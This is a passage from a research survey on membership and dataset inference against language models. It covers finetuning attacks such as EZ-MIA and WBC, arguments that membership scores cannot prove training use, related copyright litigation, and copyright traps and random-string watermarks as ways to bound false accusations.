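The Hacker News result also varies widely between runs. Its AUC of 0.709 is the mean of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.34, so at least one run must have been below 0.5. The way Puerto and colleagues built the collections may explain this. They had too few held-out documents for separate collections (only 4,800 for arXiv), so they drew 1,000 overlapping collections from the same pool. If the non-members in that pool are slightly harder to predict than the members, nearly every collection will show the same difference.

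### Dataset inference

Puerto and colleagues adapted their method from dataset inference, which tests whether a model trained on a whole data set rather than on one text. The version for language models comes from Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*. It doesn't require any known members, but it does require a validation set: unpublished texts of the same origin as the suspect texts. Their example is an author who has rejected drafts of a published book, though whether drafts are a fair comparison is a separate question. The test has four steps:

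1. Divide both the suspect set and the validation set into parts A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text in the A parts, and fit a linear model that uses them to tell suspect texts from validation texts.
3. Apply the fitted model to the B parts, which gives one combined score per text.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts in B have more member-like scores on average than the validation texts.

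The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sets really have the same average. Maini and colleagues repeat the procedure with ten random divisions and combine the p-values.

The fitting step is needed because no single score worked on every kind of text. For example, scores based on altered copies of a text were important for Common Crawl web pages, but another collection of web pages required perplexity. Fitting and testing use separate texts so that accidental patterns in the fitting texts don't inflate the test result.

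Maini and colleagues tested Pythia models on 20 subsets of the Pile. For the 12-billion-parameter model, comparing 1,000 training texts with 1,000 validation texts gave a p-value below their cutoff of 0.1 on every subset, and often below 10⁻³⁰. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets. When they compared two halves of the validation data, the p-value was always above 0.1, so there were no false positives.

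This control has two weaknesses. Zero false positives in 20 comparisons is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 14%. More importantly, comparing two halves of the same validation set can't reveal a difference between the validation set and the training set. Maini and colleagues mention that the Pile's validation data was deduplicated against its training data, and such one-sided filtering can make the two sets differ in ways unrelated to membership.

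The tiny p-values add to this concern. With 1,000 texts per group, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ requires an effect size (d) of about 0.5, equivalent to an AUC of 0.64 on single texts. Most individual tests did far worse on the Pile. Combining 52 scores may account for some of the improvement, but the fitted model could also have learned to recognise a slight difference between the two sets. A better control would run the same comparison on a model that had never been trained on the Pile, because any difference found there could not come from membership.

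### Pooling also amplifies distribution shift

The formula for z applies to any difference between the groups. Suppose the model trained on none of the texts, but the validation texts are harder to predict by 0.04 of the spread. With 12,000 texts per group, the expected z is again 3.09, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the model trained on the suspect set. Collecting more texts makes this mistake more likely, since quadrupling the number of texts doubles z.

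The usual checks for distribution shift are not sensitive enough to prevent this. A blind classifier that relies only on a shift of 0.04 has an AUC of at most about 0.511. A check on 1,000 texts per group has a standard error of about 0.013 and would probably miss the shift. To rule out a shift that small, the tester needs about as many texts for the check as for the test itself.

*Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) makes the same objection to dataset inference, and shows how a non-member set can get a very low p-value when the validation set differs from it. The paper proposes measuring how the model's loss on each set changes when the texts are paraphrased, instead of comparing the two sets directly.

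The problem also occurs with texts by the same kind of author. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested dataset inference on blog posts and found a significant rate of false positives. Each post has its own topic and vocabulary, so even two sets of posts that the model hadn't trained on differed in perplexity. Taking more passages from each post widened the gap. The paper proposes generating the held-out texts with a language model so that they match the suspect texts more closely.

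However, generated text introduces its own difference. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested several methods for detecting benchmark questions in training data. Standard dataset inference worked in a controlled test, but not reliably on real benchmarks, whose training and test questions may come from different distributions. With generated held-out texts, the mismatch between real and synthetic writing outweighed the membership signal on benchmark-sized sets. On Common Crawl text, the method produced p-values for a small Pythia model of 0.583 for data it had trained on and 0.396 for data it hadn't, so it missed the training data and found stronger evidence of membership for the unseen data. Across all the methods, just over 60% of the verdicts were correct.

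A newer variant doesn't need token probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces CatShift, which finetunes the target model on part of the suspect data and measures how much its output changes on the rest. The paper reports larger changes for data the model had originally trained on, and better results than earlier dataset inference methods. The tester needs a service that allows finetuning. Topic and style could also affect how quickly a model adapts, so this approach may not avoid the problem of finding comparable non-members.

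### Finetuned models

Finetuning makes the membership signal of each text much stronger. In a typical finetuning experiment, each text is one of only 10,000, the model sees it three times, and no later training makes the model forget it. The published base model is also an excellent reference, because an attacker can use it to measure how likely each text was before finetuning.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, introduced an attack called EZ-MIA that uses this advantage. It considers only the positions where the finetuned model's first choice of token is wrong. At each of these, it measures how finetuning changed the log-probability of the correct token, and then computes

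EZ score = sum of all the rises / sum of all the falls

In the ferret sentence, the model's first choice would be wrong at "Ysolde" and "ferrets". Training has little left to change where the model already predicts correctly. If finetuning raised the probability of "Ysolde" from 0.02 to 0.03 and lowered that of "ferrets" from 0.10 to 0.09, the log probabilities would rise by 0.41 and fall by 0.11, and the score, which is the ratio of the two, would be about 3.8. Using a ratio keeps texts with unusually large changes in both directions from getting extreme scores.

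Ilić and colleagues finetuned models on 10,000 passages of 128 tokens and tested whether the attack could distinguish these passages from 10,000 others in the same data set. They adjusted all the weights of GPT-2. For the larger models they used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The table gives AUCs, and its last column gives the attack's true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

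| Data | Model and finetuning | Loss | Reference model | EZ-MIA | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | GPT-2, all weights | 0.725 | 0.810 | 0.984 | 66.3% |
| BBC news (XSum) | GPT-2, all weights | 0.742 | 0.961 | 0.993 | 82.6% |
| Wikipedia | Llama-2 7B, LoRA | 0.553 | 0.623 | 0.771 | 9.4% |
| BBC news (XSum) | Llama-2 7B, LoRA | 0.579 | 0.799 | 0.840 | 17.6% |
| Short news (AG News) | Llama-2 7B, LoRA | 0.691 | 0.844 | 0.961 | 46.7% |

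These results are good enough to identify individual texts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, EZ-MIA detected 14.0% of the Wikipedia passages used to finetune GPT-2. Among 10,000 texts that include 100 members, it would flag about 14 members and 10 non-members, so more than half of the flagged texts would be members.

Detection depends heavily on the finetuning method. On the BBC articles, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 82.6% with full finetuning to 1.5% with LoRA for GPT-2, and from 99.0% to 17.6% for Llama-2. A failed attack on a LoRA model therefore doesn't show that full finetuning on the same data would be safe.

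In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on 10,000 synthetic educational texts for three epochs. The loss per token fell by an average of 0.393 on members, but also by 0.331 on non-members, because the model had learned the general style and vocabulary. The largest drops dominated the average, but they were useless for identifying members because they occurred on terms common throughout the data set.

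The clearest difference was on tokens that the finetuned model predicted worse than the base model. When training makes typical words more probable, it must make others less probable, but training on a text seems to reduce this drop for the words in that text. EZ-MIA's score would benefit from this, since it penalises falls in probability.

The WBC attack slides a short window along the text and checks at each position whether the finetuned model has a lower total loss than the base model. Each window counts as one vote, however large the difference, so a few extreme tokens can't decide the result. The score is the share of votes for membership, averaged over ten window sizes from 2 to 40 tokens. Across eleven data sets, WBC had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the strongest earlier attack. Its true positive rate at 1% false positives was 14.6%, compared with 5.2% for the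 earlier attack.

Chen and colleagues also ran a bag-of-words classifier as a blind baseline. Its AUC was between 0.493 and 0.500 on three of the synthetic data sets where WBC clearly beat guessing, so differences in vocabulary don't explain WBC's result. WBC's AUC rose with text length, from 0.606 at 64 tokens to 0.833 at 512. Paraphrasing selected training texts before finetuning lowered it from 0.837 to 0.494 without making the model any worse at prediction. Like the older tests, WBC detects training on exact wording, so a developer can easily avoid detection by paraphrasing.

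The two papers report different results for small models. WBC had an AUC of only 0.505 on GPT-2, while EZ-MIA was almost perfect on the same model. The data and text lengths differed, and Ilić and colleagues used twice the learning rate that Chen and colleagues report for their token analysis, so how a model is trained may matter more than which attack is used. Knowing that a model was finetuned isn't enough to tell how exposed its training texts are.

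### Why these attacks don't carry over to pretraining

EZ-MIA and WBC both depend on comparing the target with the same model just before it saw the data. For a pretrained model, that earlier version is a network with random weights. When Ilić and colleagues used such a network as the reference for a finetuned GPT-2 XL, EZ-MIA's AUC fell from 0.895 to 0.591. A different pretrained model works better as a reference, but the attack is still much weaker. WBC's AUC dropped from 0.837 to 0.673 when the reference for Pythia was GPT-J, a larger model with a different architecture. Without any reference, it was 0.569.

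The signal also weakens as the data set grows. Ilić and colleagues finetuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA on larger and larger sets of Wikipedia passages:

| Members | Loss | Reference model | EZ-MIA | Approximate d of EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.583 | 0.684 | 0.870 | 1.6 |
| 50,000 | 0.562 | 0.629 | 0.797 | 1.2 |
| 250,000 | 0.542 | 0.595 | 0.724 | 0.8 |

With 25 times as much data, d is about half as large. The deduplicated Pile would make about 1.6 billion passages of this length. If d kept falling at the same rate, it would be about 0.15 at that size, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.54. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiment and still assumes three epochs and a perfect reference model, neither of which applies to ordinary pretraining. Ilić and colleagues describe pretraining data as an open challenge.

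Pooling also works after finetuning and needs far fewer texts. Puerto and colleagues finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on held-out Wikipedia articles for four epochs. Detection had an AUC of only 0.577 for single paragraphs but 0.997 for collections of 500 articles, compared with 0.665 for the same model's pretraining data. On a small model finetuned to answer questions with written reasoning, the AUC was 0.793 for a single question and 0.993 for a set of 20. An auditor could therefore check whether a model was finetuned on a modest set of test questions, provided comparable unused questions exist.

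### Repeated and distinctive text

More copies make a text easier to detect, but no fixed number is enough in every case. The table combines EZ-MIA's results on GPT-2 XL with three experiments described earlier: the passages planted in CroissantLLM, Hayes and colleagues' repeated passes over 7 million texts, and Shilov and colleagues' passages inserted in books.

| Training | Copies or passes | AUC | Approximate d |
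|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 3 trillion tokens, loss test | 10 → 1,000 | 0.509 → 0.592 | 0.03 → 0.33 |
| Pretraining on 7 million texts, LiRA | 1 → 10 | 0.573 → 0.797 | 0.26 → 1.18 |
| Finetuning on 100 books, reference test | 1 → 10 | 0.59 → 0.90 | 0.32 → 1.81 |
| Finetuning on news articles, EZ-MIA | 1 → 3 | 0.895 → 0.957 | 1.77 → 2.43 |

In every row, d grows more slowly than the number of copies. Data set size matters at least as much, since ten copies among 3 trillion tokens were nearly undetectable, while one copy in a small finetuning set was easy to find. But the rows use different attacks and texts, and the value for ten planted copies is so close to chance that its d could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

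Repetition also reduces the number of texts needed for pooling. Reaching an expected z of 3.09 takes roughly 20,000 texts per group when d is 0.03, but fewer than 200 when d is 0.33. Maini and colleagues limited dataset inference to 500 texts and found p-values below 0.1 more often for Pythia models trained on the original Pile than for those trained on the deduplicated version.

Distinctive wording can also help, as it did with LiRA, but only if the test corrects for difficulty. Under a plain loss test, unusual words make a member look like a non-member. The number of copies also does not reliably predict detection across different kinds of text, as the mathematics problems in OLMo-Detect showed.

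## Can a membership score prove that a model was trained on a text?

Suppose a newspaper shows a judge that a model has an unusually low loss on one of its articles. The developer can reply that the loss would have been just as low without the article in the training data. To answer that, the newspaper has to know how often models that hadn't trained on the article would score so low. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can measure this false positive rate for a large commercial model. Their argument doesn't depend on the strength of the signal, so it also applies to better attacks that researchers may invent later.

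### What the false positive rate has to measure

Most experiments on language models test many texts on one model, so the false positive rate is a share of texts. The dispute over the newspaper's article concerns a single text, so the relevant question is what models the developer might have produced without it.

The statement "the article was not in the training data" is too vague to serve as a null hypothesis. It could cover every imaginable training set without the article, including sets that contain a near-copy of it. Zhang and colleagues make it precise with a thought experiment. The developer has collected a training set D that includes the text x, and flips a fair coin to decide whether to remove x. Removing it leaves D₀, and keeping it leaves D₁, which is the same as D. The developer then trains a model f on the result. The two hypotheses are:

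- H₀: the developer trained f on D₀, without x.
- H₁: the developer trained f on D₁, with x.

The tester computes a score T(f, x) and concludes that x is a member if the score falls in a region S, such as all losses below 2. The false positive rate is then

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], with f drawn from Train(D₀)

Train(D₀) stands for all the models that the developer's procedure could produce from D₀. These models differ because of random choices such as the order of the texts. The text x and everything else in D, including any pages that quote x, stay the same throughout. If x is flagged because those quotations lower the loss, the flag counts as a false positive.

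The direct way to measure this rate is to train many models on D₀ and count the flags. LiRA does roughly this in the laboratory with its OUT models. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need to train about 300 models and get no false positives. An outsider doesn't know D or the training procedure, and even the developer could hardly afford to train a frontier model 300 times.

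### The "bad model" example

A tester who has only one model can still try the test on many other texts that certainly weren't in the training data. This gives an estimate that is easy to compute:

estimated FPR = share of known non-members x′ for which T(f, x′) ∈ S

Zhang and colleagues use a simple example to show how wrong a false positive rate estimated from other unseen texts can be. Suppose that half of the models trained without a text x have a loss of 0 on it, and the other half have a loss of 1. All of these models have a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. The tester flags x if its loss is below 0.5. This wrongly flags x for half of the models trained without it, so the true false positive rate is 1/2. But the other texts never have a loss below 0.5, so the estimate is 0 no matter how many of them the tester checks.

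Real texts seldom behave so erratically. When Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on retrained models, hardly any non-members had verdicts that were close to a coin flip. But LiRA adjusts for each text's difficulty, and a plain loss test does not. Nearly every model has a low loss on a standard software licence, whether or not the licence was in its training data. A plain loss test would therefore flag the licence in almost every training run, even with a threshold that flags only 1% of unseen texts overall.

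Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often wrongly flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They imagine an auditor who presents membership scores to a judge or jury. The accused company could discredit the auditor by showing how often the attack wrongly flags these similar non-members, whatever its average error rate.

There is a way to get a valid rate without retraining. Suppose an author chooses the published text at random from N equally suitable versions and keeps the others private. Later, she ranks all N versions by the model's loss and accuses the developer only if the published one is among the k lowest. If the model doesn't depend on her choice, the published version is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so

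FPR ≤ k/N

With 1,000 versions and k = 10, the rate is at most 1%. A model may behave oddly on one version, but the author is unlikely to have picked it, and the bound already accounts for the chance that she did. The method requires a truly random choice and a model that is independent of it. Zhang and colleagues use these two conditions to judge three substitutes for retraining that other researchers have proposed.

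### Comparing with later texts

The simplest substitute is to compare the disputed text with texts published after the training cutoff. The main advantage is that a judge can easily check the dates and be confident that the later texts are non-members. But a 2019 article isn't a random draw from a set of 2024 articles, so the bound on the ranking doesn't hold.

Maini and colleagues showed how the difference in dates can lead to false accusations. WikiMIA compares old Wikipedia articles with new ones, and they replaced the old ones with articles from the Pile's held-out data, which the Pythia models had not trained on. Min-K% still separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.7, and scored the older articles as more likely to be members.

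### Matching the comparison texts

The best defence of matching is the narrow window used by Meeus and colleagues, which compares suspect texts from just before the cutoff with texts from just after it. They borrowed the idea from economics, where researchers estimate the effect of a welfare programme by comparing people just above and just below its income limit. These two groups should differ in little except whether they were in the programme.

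Zhang and colleagues accept that matching can reduce the shift, but point out that it helps with few texts. A newspaper could test its articles from the last weeks before the cutoff, but not its archive. Even those recent articles may not be in the training data. If the developer of a model with an April 2023 cutoff collected its news articles in 2022, every article from April is a non-member, although the developer did use the newspaper's work. Recent articles have also had less time to spread across the web, so the training data probably contains fewer copies of them.

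The cutoff may also be inaccurate. OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data can include some material from after the official date. Most of these problems put non-members among the suspect texts or members among the comparison texts, which makes the test miss real members. They therefore hurt the newspaper more than a wrongly accused developer. The risk of a false accusation comes mainly from differences that remain between the suspect and comparison texts after matching.

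Researchers can avoid these difficulties with models such as Pythia, whose held-out data is public. But an error rate measured on Pythia applies only to Pythia and the texts in that experiment. It doesn't show how often another company's model would have a low loss on a particular article by chance.

### Comparing with unpublished drafts

The third substitute, used in dataset inference, is to compare the published text with private texts, such as the author's rejected drafts. This has advantages over the other two methods because the drafts have the same author and subject as the published text, they can come from any year, and a developer can't have trained on them if they never left the author's computer.

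But an author doesn't choose the final draft at random. It is usually more complete and better edited, which may make it easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues consider it a more serious problem that publication changes what other people write. They imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list, so that the book could just as well have been *Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone*. The two names are about equally common in Britain. The random draw satisfies the first condition.

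Suppose a developer removes every excerpt of the novels from its training data and trains only on openly licensed material such as Wikipedia. The model will still learn a lot about Harry Potter from encyclopedia articles, but nothing about Leo Osborne. It will almost certainly have a lower loss on the published book than on the alternative version. The ranking test would wrongly indicate that the developer trained on the book.

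The error arises because the author's choice affects the model even though the model never trained on her text. A correct comparison would need a model trained on a web in which the book had appeared as *Leo Osborne*, with every review and fan page changed to match. Zhang and colleagues mention a lawsuit in which authors cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books, but a model could learn to do that from the books' Wikipedia pages.

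How much this matters depends on the text. For a world-famous novel, the effect could be much larger than that of training on the book itself. For a technical manual that nobody has quoted or reviewed, the effect should be close to zero, though the author can't easily prove that nobody has. How much this matters also depends on whether the author accuses the developer of training on the book itself or on her words from any source.

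### How defenders of dataset inference have replied

Pratyush Maini, the lead researcher on the original method, and coauthors concede part of the criticism in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, which reports the false positives on blog posts mentioned earlier. They shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger, finetuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them, and compared two groups of posts that the model had not seen. Dataset inference gave p-values of 0.002 or less in all five versions of the experiment, so it would have led to a false accusation every time. A text classifier could barely tell the two groups apart, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59.

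Differences in topic between posts may not be the only cause. The experiment took several passages from each post, and if the test treated them as independent, it would have overstated the evidence. The paper also warns that an author could supply unsuitable comparison texts to falsely accuse a developer.

Its proposed solution replaces the private drafts with generated text. A language model trained on the author's work is given the beginning of a short passage and generates a new ending. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated ones the comparison set. To correct for differences between human and generated writing, the team trains two classifiers to tell the endings apart. One receives only the text, while the other also receives the target model's membership scores. The test is positive only if the scores make the second classifier significantly better than the first.

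With a cutoff of 0.05, this test gave the right answer for the blog, with a p-value of 0.01 for the training posts and 0.13 for the unseen ones. It also correctly identified the training and held-out data from 16 parts of the Pile. But four of the held-out sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, and zero false positives in 16 trials is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 17%.

The new method partly addresses the Harry Potter objection. A generator trained on the novels would also write about Harry, so his name would no longer separate the real endings from the generated ones. But fans quote the real sentences, not the generated sentences. A model trained on those quotations would have a lower loss on the real endings, and the text classifier can't identify which sentences are famous. The method was also much less successful in later tests on benchmark data, described in the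 previous section.

*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer method, which estimates what share of a data set a developer used. The share can matter legally because American fair-use law considers how much of a work someone took. So far, the method has been applied only to image generators. It compares the suspect images with artificial variations of them, and its average error on one large model was about 0.06. But the experiments excluded the case in which the developer had used none of the images, so they provide no evidence about how often the method would wrongly indicate that a developer had used some.

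### Evidence that falls short of proof

A membership score can be evidence even without a guaranteed error rate. But the strength of that evidence depends on the true and false positive rates for the disputed text and model, and the tester has to guess both.

Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer trained a model on an article, and that a test would flag the article in 25% of models trained on it. The table shows how a flag should change the judge's estimate under three assumed false positive rates for this article.

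| False positive rate | Change in the odds | Probability after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | × 25 | 86% |
| 10% | × 2.5 | 38% |
| 50% | × 0.5 | 11% |

If the tester measured a rate of 1% on other texts, the first row looks right. In the "bad model" example, the last row would be closer to the truth, and the flag should lower the judge's estimate. Zhang and colleagues therefore show that the strength of the evidence is unknown, not that it has no value.

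An expert could try to narrow the range by testing comparable models. If 20 models that certainly hadn't trained on the article all had a loss near 3, and the target's loss was 2, most people would find this informative. But the expert would still be assuming that the target would have behaved like the other 20 if it hadn't trained on the article. The developer's expert could point to differences in the training data, and neither side could settle the matter by experiment.

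In an American civil case, a plaintiff generally has to show only that a claim is more likely than not to be true. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider a technique's known or potential error rate when they assess expert evidence, but it set no maximum. A court could therefore admit a membership score without a strict bound on its error rate. The opposing side would have an obvious objection, however, if the only known error rate came from other texts or other models.

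In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) argue that a method must survive attempts to evade it, because a developer could paraphrase texts before training. They finetuned a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA on paraphrases that kept the meaning of the originals, then tested nine attacks with the original texts. The attacks did much worse than on a model finetuned on the originals, although some signal remained in certain settings. The researchers conclude that membership scores are insufficient on their own.

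This is good evidence that a low score can't clear a developer. It is weaker evidence against relying on a high score, because a developer's ability to avoid detection doesn't make a false accusation more likely. A test that scored texts by meaning alone would also have trouble distinguishing a newspaper's article from a rival's independent report of the same event.

An auditor who only needs to decide where to look can tolerate a much less certain error rate. If a score suggests that a model trained on medical records, the auditor can ask the developer to search its data, and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary search. Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests for this kind of filtering, and for measuring privacy protection in experiments where researchers control the training and can repeat it without the text.

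### What lawsuits have relied on instead

Maini and colleagues imagined a trusted arbiter, such as a law enforcement agency, that would obtain the model's loss on the disputed texts and run the test. But an arbiter that could demand these losses could often demand the training data too. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce Training Data* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI in January 2025 to give plaintiffs a complete training data set. Finding a text in the training data is far stronger evidence than any membership score.

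According to Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library*, the main dispute in two prominent American rulings from 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, was whether the companies' unauthorised use of books for training was fair use, not whether the models had been trained on them. Ertan and colleagues note that the *Bartz* decision relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

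The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* also failed to produce evidence that Meta's Llama models reproduced their protected expression, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*. The judge discussed this when considering whether Meta had harmed the market for their books. A plaintiff may therefore need evidence about a model's output even when both sides agree on what was in its training data.

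Recent complaints rely heavily on public information about data sets. USA Today's publisher sued OpenAI in October 2026 and alleged that more than 160,000 entries from its websites appear in WebText, the collection OpenAI built for GPT-2. Legal 500's *AI Training Data, Copyright Risk And Commercial Liability* (2026) reports that the complaint also describes tests in which GPT-5.6 found and summarised particular articles. Such summaries are weak evidence of training if the model can look up articles on the web.

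Owners of Elvis Presley's songs sued Anthropic the same month. Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026) describes their case as based on where the company obtained the lyrics, with alleged sources including lyrics websites and public collections such as the Pile. According to Mondaq's *Authors Hit Salesforce Copyright Class Action For Training AI On "Shadow Library" Data*, a complaint by authors against Salesforce cites the company's own descriptions of its training data and alleges that it later replaced them with vaguer wording. The courts have yet to test these allegations.

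Other plaintiffs have relied on text that a model reproduced, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the typical evidence in earlier lawsuits, including the *New York Times* case against OpenAI. Courts are also starting to see more elaborate tests of model behaviour. *Authors* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a dispute over an expert who used a language model to help test whether another model had memorized authors' works and styles. The authors argued in August 2026 that the judge should admit his opinion.

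None of these accounts mentions a membership score as the basis of a claim or a ruling. Such scores may still have been used in sealed expert reports or unpublished audits, and they could become more necessary where disclosure fails. *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma for Copyright Holders' Infringement Claims* (Morgante, 2025) describes how hard it is to prove that a developer used a work when the developer keeps its data sets secret, and cites a federal judge's dismissal of a group of authors' direct infringement claim.

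Court-ordered disclosure can also be incomplete. In a case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge called it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used only nine, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. In such a case, high membership scores on many other magazine issues could help the plaintiffs argue for a wider search, even if the scores couldn't prove that any one issue was in the data.

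## What would reliable detection require?

An ordinary membership score has no known error rate for a disputed text, because outsiders can't retrain the model without that text. The text's owner can avoid this problem by making a random choice before publishing it. Many useful tests rely on such a choice, while others look for a passage that a model would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

### The rank bound

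Suppose a news publisher has 1,000 random strings. It draws one, prints it in an article as an identifier, and keeps the other 999 secret. After a company releases a model, the publisher computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model trained on the article, the published string should rank near the top.

This is the ranking test from the previous section, with a short string in place of a whole text. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the model doesn't depend on the draw, the chance that the published string ranks in the top k is

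FPR ≤ k/|X|

where |X| is the number of strings. Any model trained without the published string puts the 1,000 strings in a fixed order, and at most k of them can be in the top k. The draw had no influence on this order, so the chance that it picked one of those k is at most k/1,000, whichever model the developer trained.

If the identifier ranks first, k is 1 and the bound is 1 in 1,000.

A known error rate makes the result much easier to interpret. Suppose a judge initially sees a 20% chance that the developer used the article, and she expects the identifier to rank first in 25% of models trained on it. If the identifier does rank first, her estimate rises to at least 98%. If she instead expects it to rank first in only 5% of such models, her estimate still rises to 93%.

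The publisher must be able to prove that it drew the string at random, for example by depositing the full list with a third party before publication. It must also count all its attempts. If it tests 20 unrelated models, the chance that the published string ranks first by chance in at least one of them is up to 2%.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, the identifier has nine digits, so there are a billion possibilities. The publisher can compare the published number with 999 others drawn at random instead of scoring them all, and the probability that it ranks first by chance is still at most 1 in 1,000.

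Random digits also help keep the model independent of the draw, because people have no reason to discuss an article's identifier the way they discuss a famous character. However, if another website copies the whole page, the model may have trained on that copy. The ranking can then show that the model trained on the publisher's text, but not where the developer got it.

The bound limits false accusations but doesn't guarantee detection. One short identifier in one article will usually leave too little trace to detect. A publisher that has 10,000 articles with separate identifiers can average their ranks. If the model wasn't trained on any of them, the average should be about 500, and an average of 491 or lower would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The articles can all have the same author and subject, because only the draws have to be independent. Differences in date or style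 can't cause a false result, since each identifier is ranked only against strings that could have appeared in the same place.

### Copyright traps

Privacy researchers call a random string planted for this purpose a canary. Mapmakers did something similar long before, adding nonexistent streets to catch anyone who copied their maps. The passages planted in CroissantLLM's training data were traps of this kind. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) varied the passages' length and the number of copies in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*.

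The traps were 25, 50 or 100 tokens long, and the researchers inserted each one at 1 to 1,000 random places in a single public-domain book. The table gives the AUC of the best test, which divides CroissantLLM's loss by that of LLaMA-2, the model that generated the traps.

| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
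| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

The model saw each copy of a trap twice during training, so 1,000 copies correspond to about 2,000 exposures. Even 100 copies of a 50-token trap were not reliably detectable. When the researchers instead repeated an ordinary 50-token excerpt from a book 100 times, the AUC was only 0.492, which suggests that the traps were not hard to detect merely because they were unrelated to the books around them.

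Less predictable traps were easier to detect. Among the longest, most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for those with the lowest perplexity to about 0.8 for those with the highest. The AUC also rose steadily during training and hadn't levelled off by the end.

The best result in the table is still weak evidence about a single book. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an AUC of 0.748 means the test catches about 8% of traps at a 1% false positive rate. An owner with several books could put a different trap in each and combine the results. By the pooling arithmetic, about eleven books would be enough, on average, to get a result that would occur by chance once in 1,000 tests.

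Space is a bigger problem for a novelist. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the experiment. A website owner can spread the copies over many pages and hide them from readers. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a crawler of the type used for Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, collected it.

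The original experiment measured AUC and didn't use the rank bound. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, object that traps of this kind can't support a hypothesis test because they involve no random choice. This is a fair criticism of how the experiment measured success, but an owner can easily fix the problem by generating 1,000 traps of the same length and perplexity, drawing one at random, and keeping the rest for comparison.

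### Does deduplication remove the traps?

Whether deduplication removes a trap depends on what the developer compares. Many developers remove duplicate documents, which leaves a trap in place if the pages around it differ. Some also remove any stretch of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once. This would delete most copies of a 100-token trap. A 25-token trap would remain, but it would be much harder to detect.

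Shilov and colleagues made slightly altered copies of each trap to avoid this kind of filter. They had found that a finetuned model memorized a passage almost as well from near-copies as from exact ones. When they chose the altered tokens at random, they had to change eight in each copy of a 100-token trap to escape the 50-token filter. When they spread the changes evenly, four were enough, because no two copies then shared a stretch long enough for the filter to catch.

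These results come from finetuning on 100 books, and nobody has shown that altered traps work as well in ordinary pretraining. A developer looking for traps could also remove them by keeping only text that is visible on the page. Meeus and colleagues found that common filters based on simple rules or perplexity left their traps in place, but those filters weren't designed to find traps.

### Random strings across a collection

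Wei and colleagues studied owners who publish many documents, such as news sites. Their simplest method adds the same random string to the end of every document. The owner later compares the model's loss on this string with its losses on other random strings. The p-value is the share of those other strings whose loss is at least as low.

The first experiments used models with 70 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens. Adding the same string to more documents lowered the model's loss on it, but going beyond about 200 documents lowered it little further. Longer strings also made detection easier, because the loss is an average over the string's tokens. That average varies less between long strings, so an unusually low value stands out more.

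The researchers then put an 80-character string in 256 documents and increased the amount of other training data. As the data grew, the string became harder to detect in a 70-million-parameter model, but its loss hardly changed in a 410-million-parameter model. When they enlarged the model and the data together, up to sixfold, the string remained easy to detect.

To test a much larger model, Wei and colleagues used random-looking strings that were already in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. These were hashes, strings of letters and digits that a program computes from a file, which programmers often post online. The team took common hashes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and compared BLOOM's loss on each with its loss on random strings of the same form.

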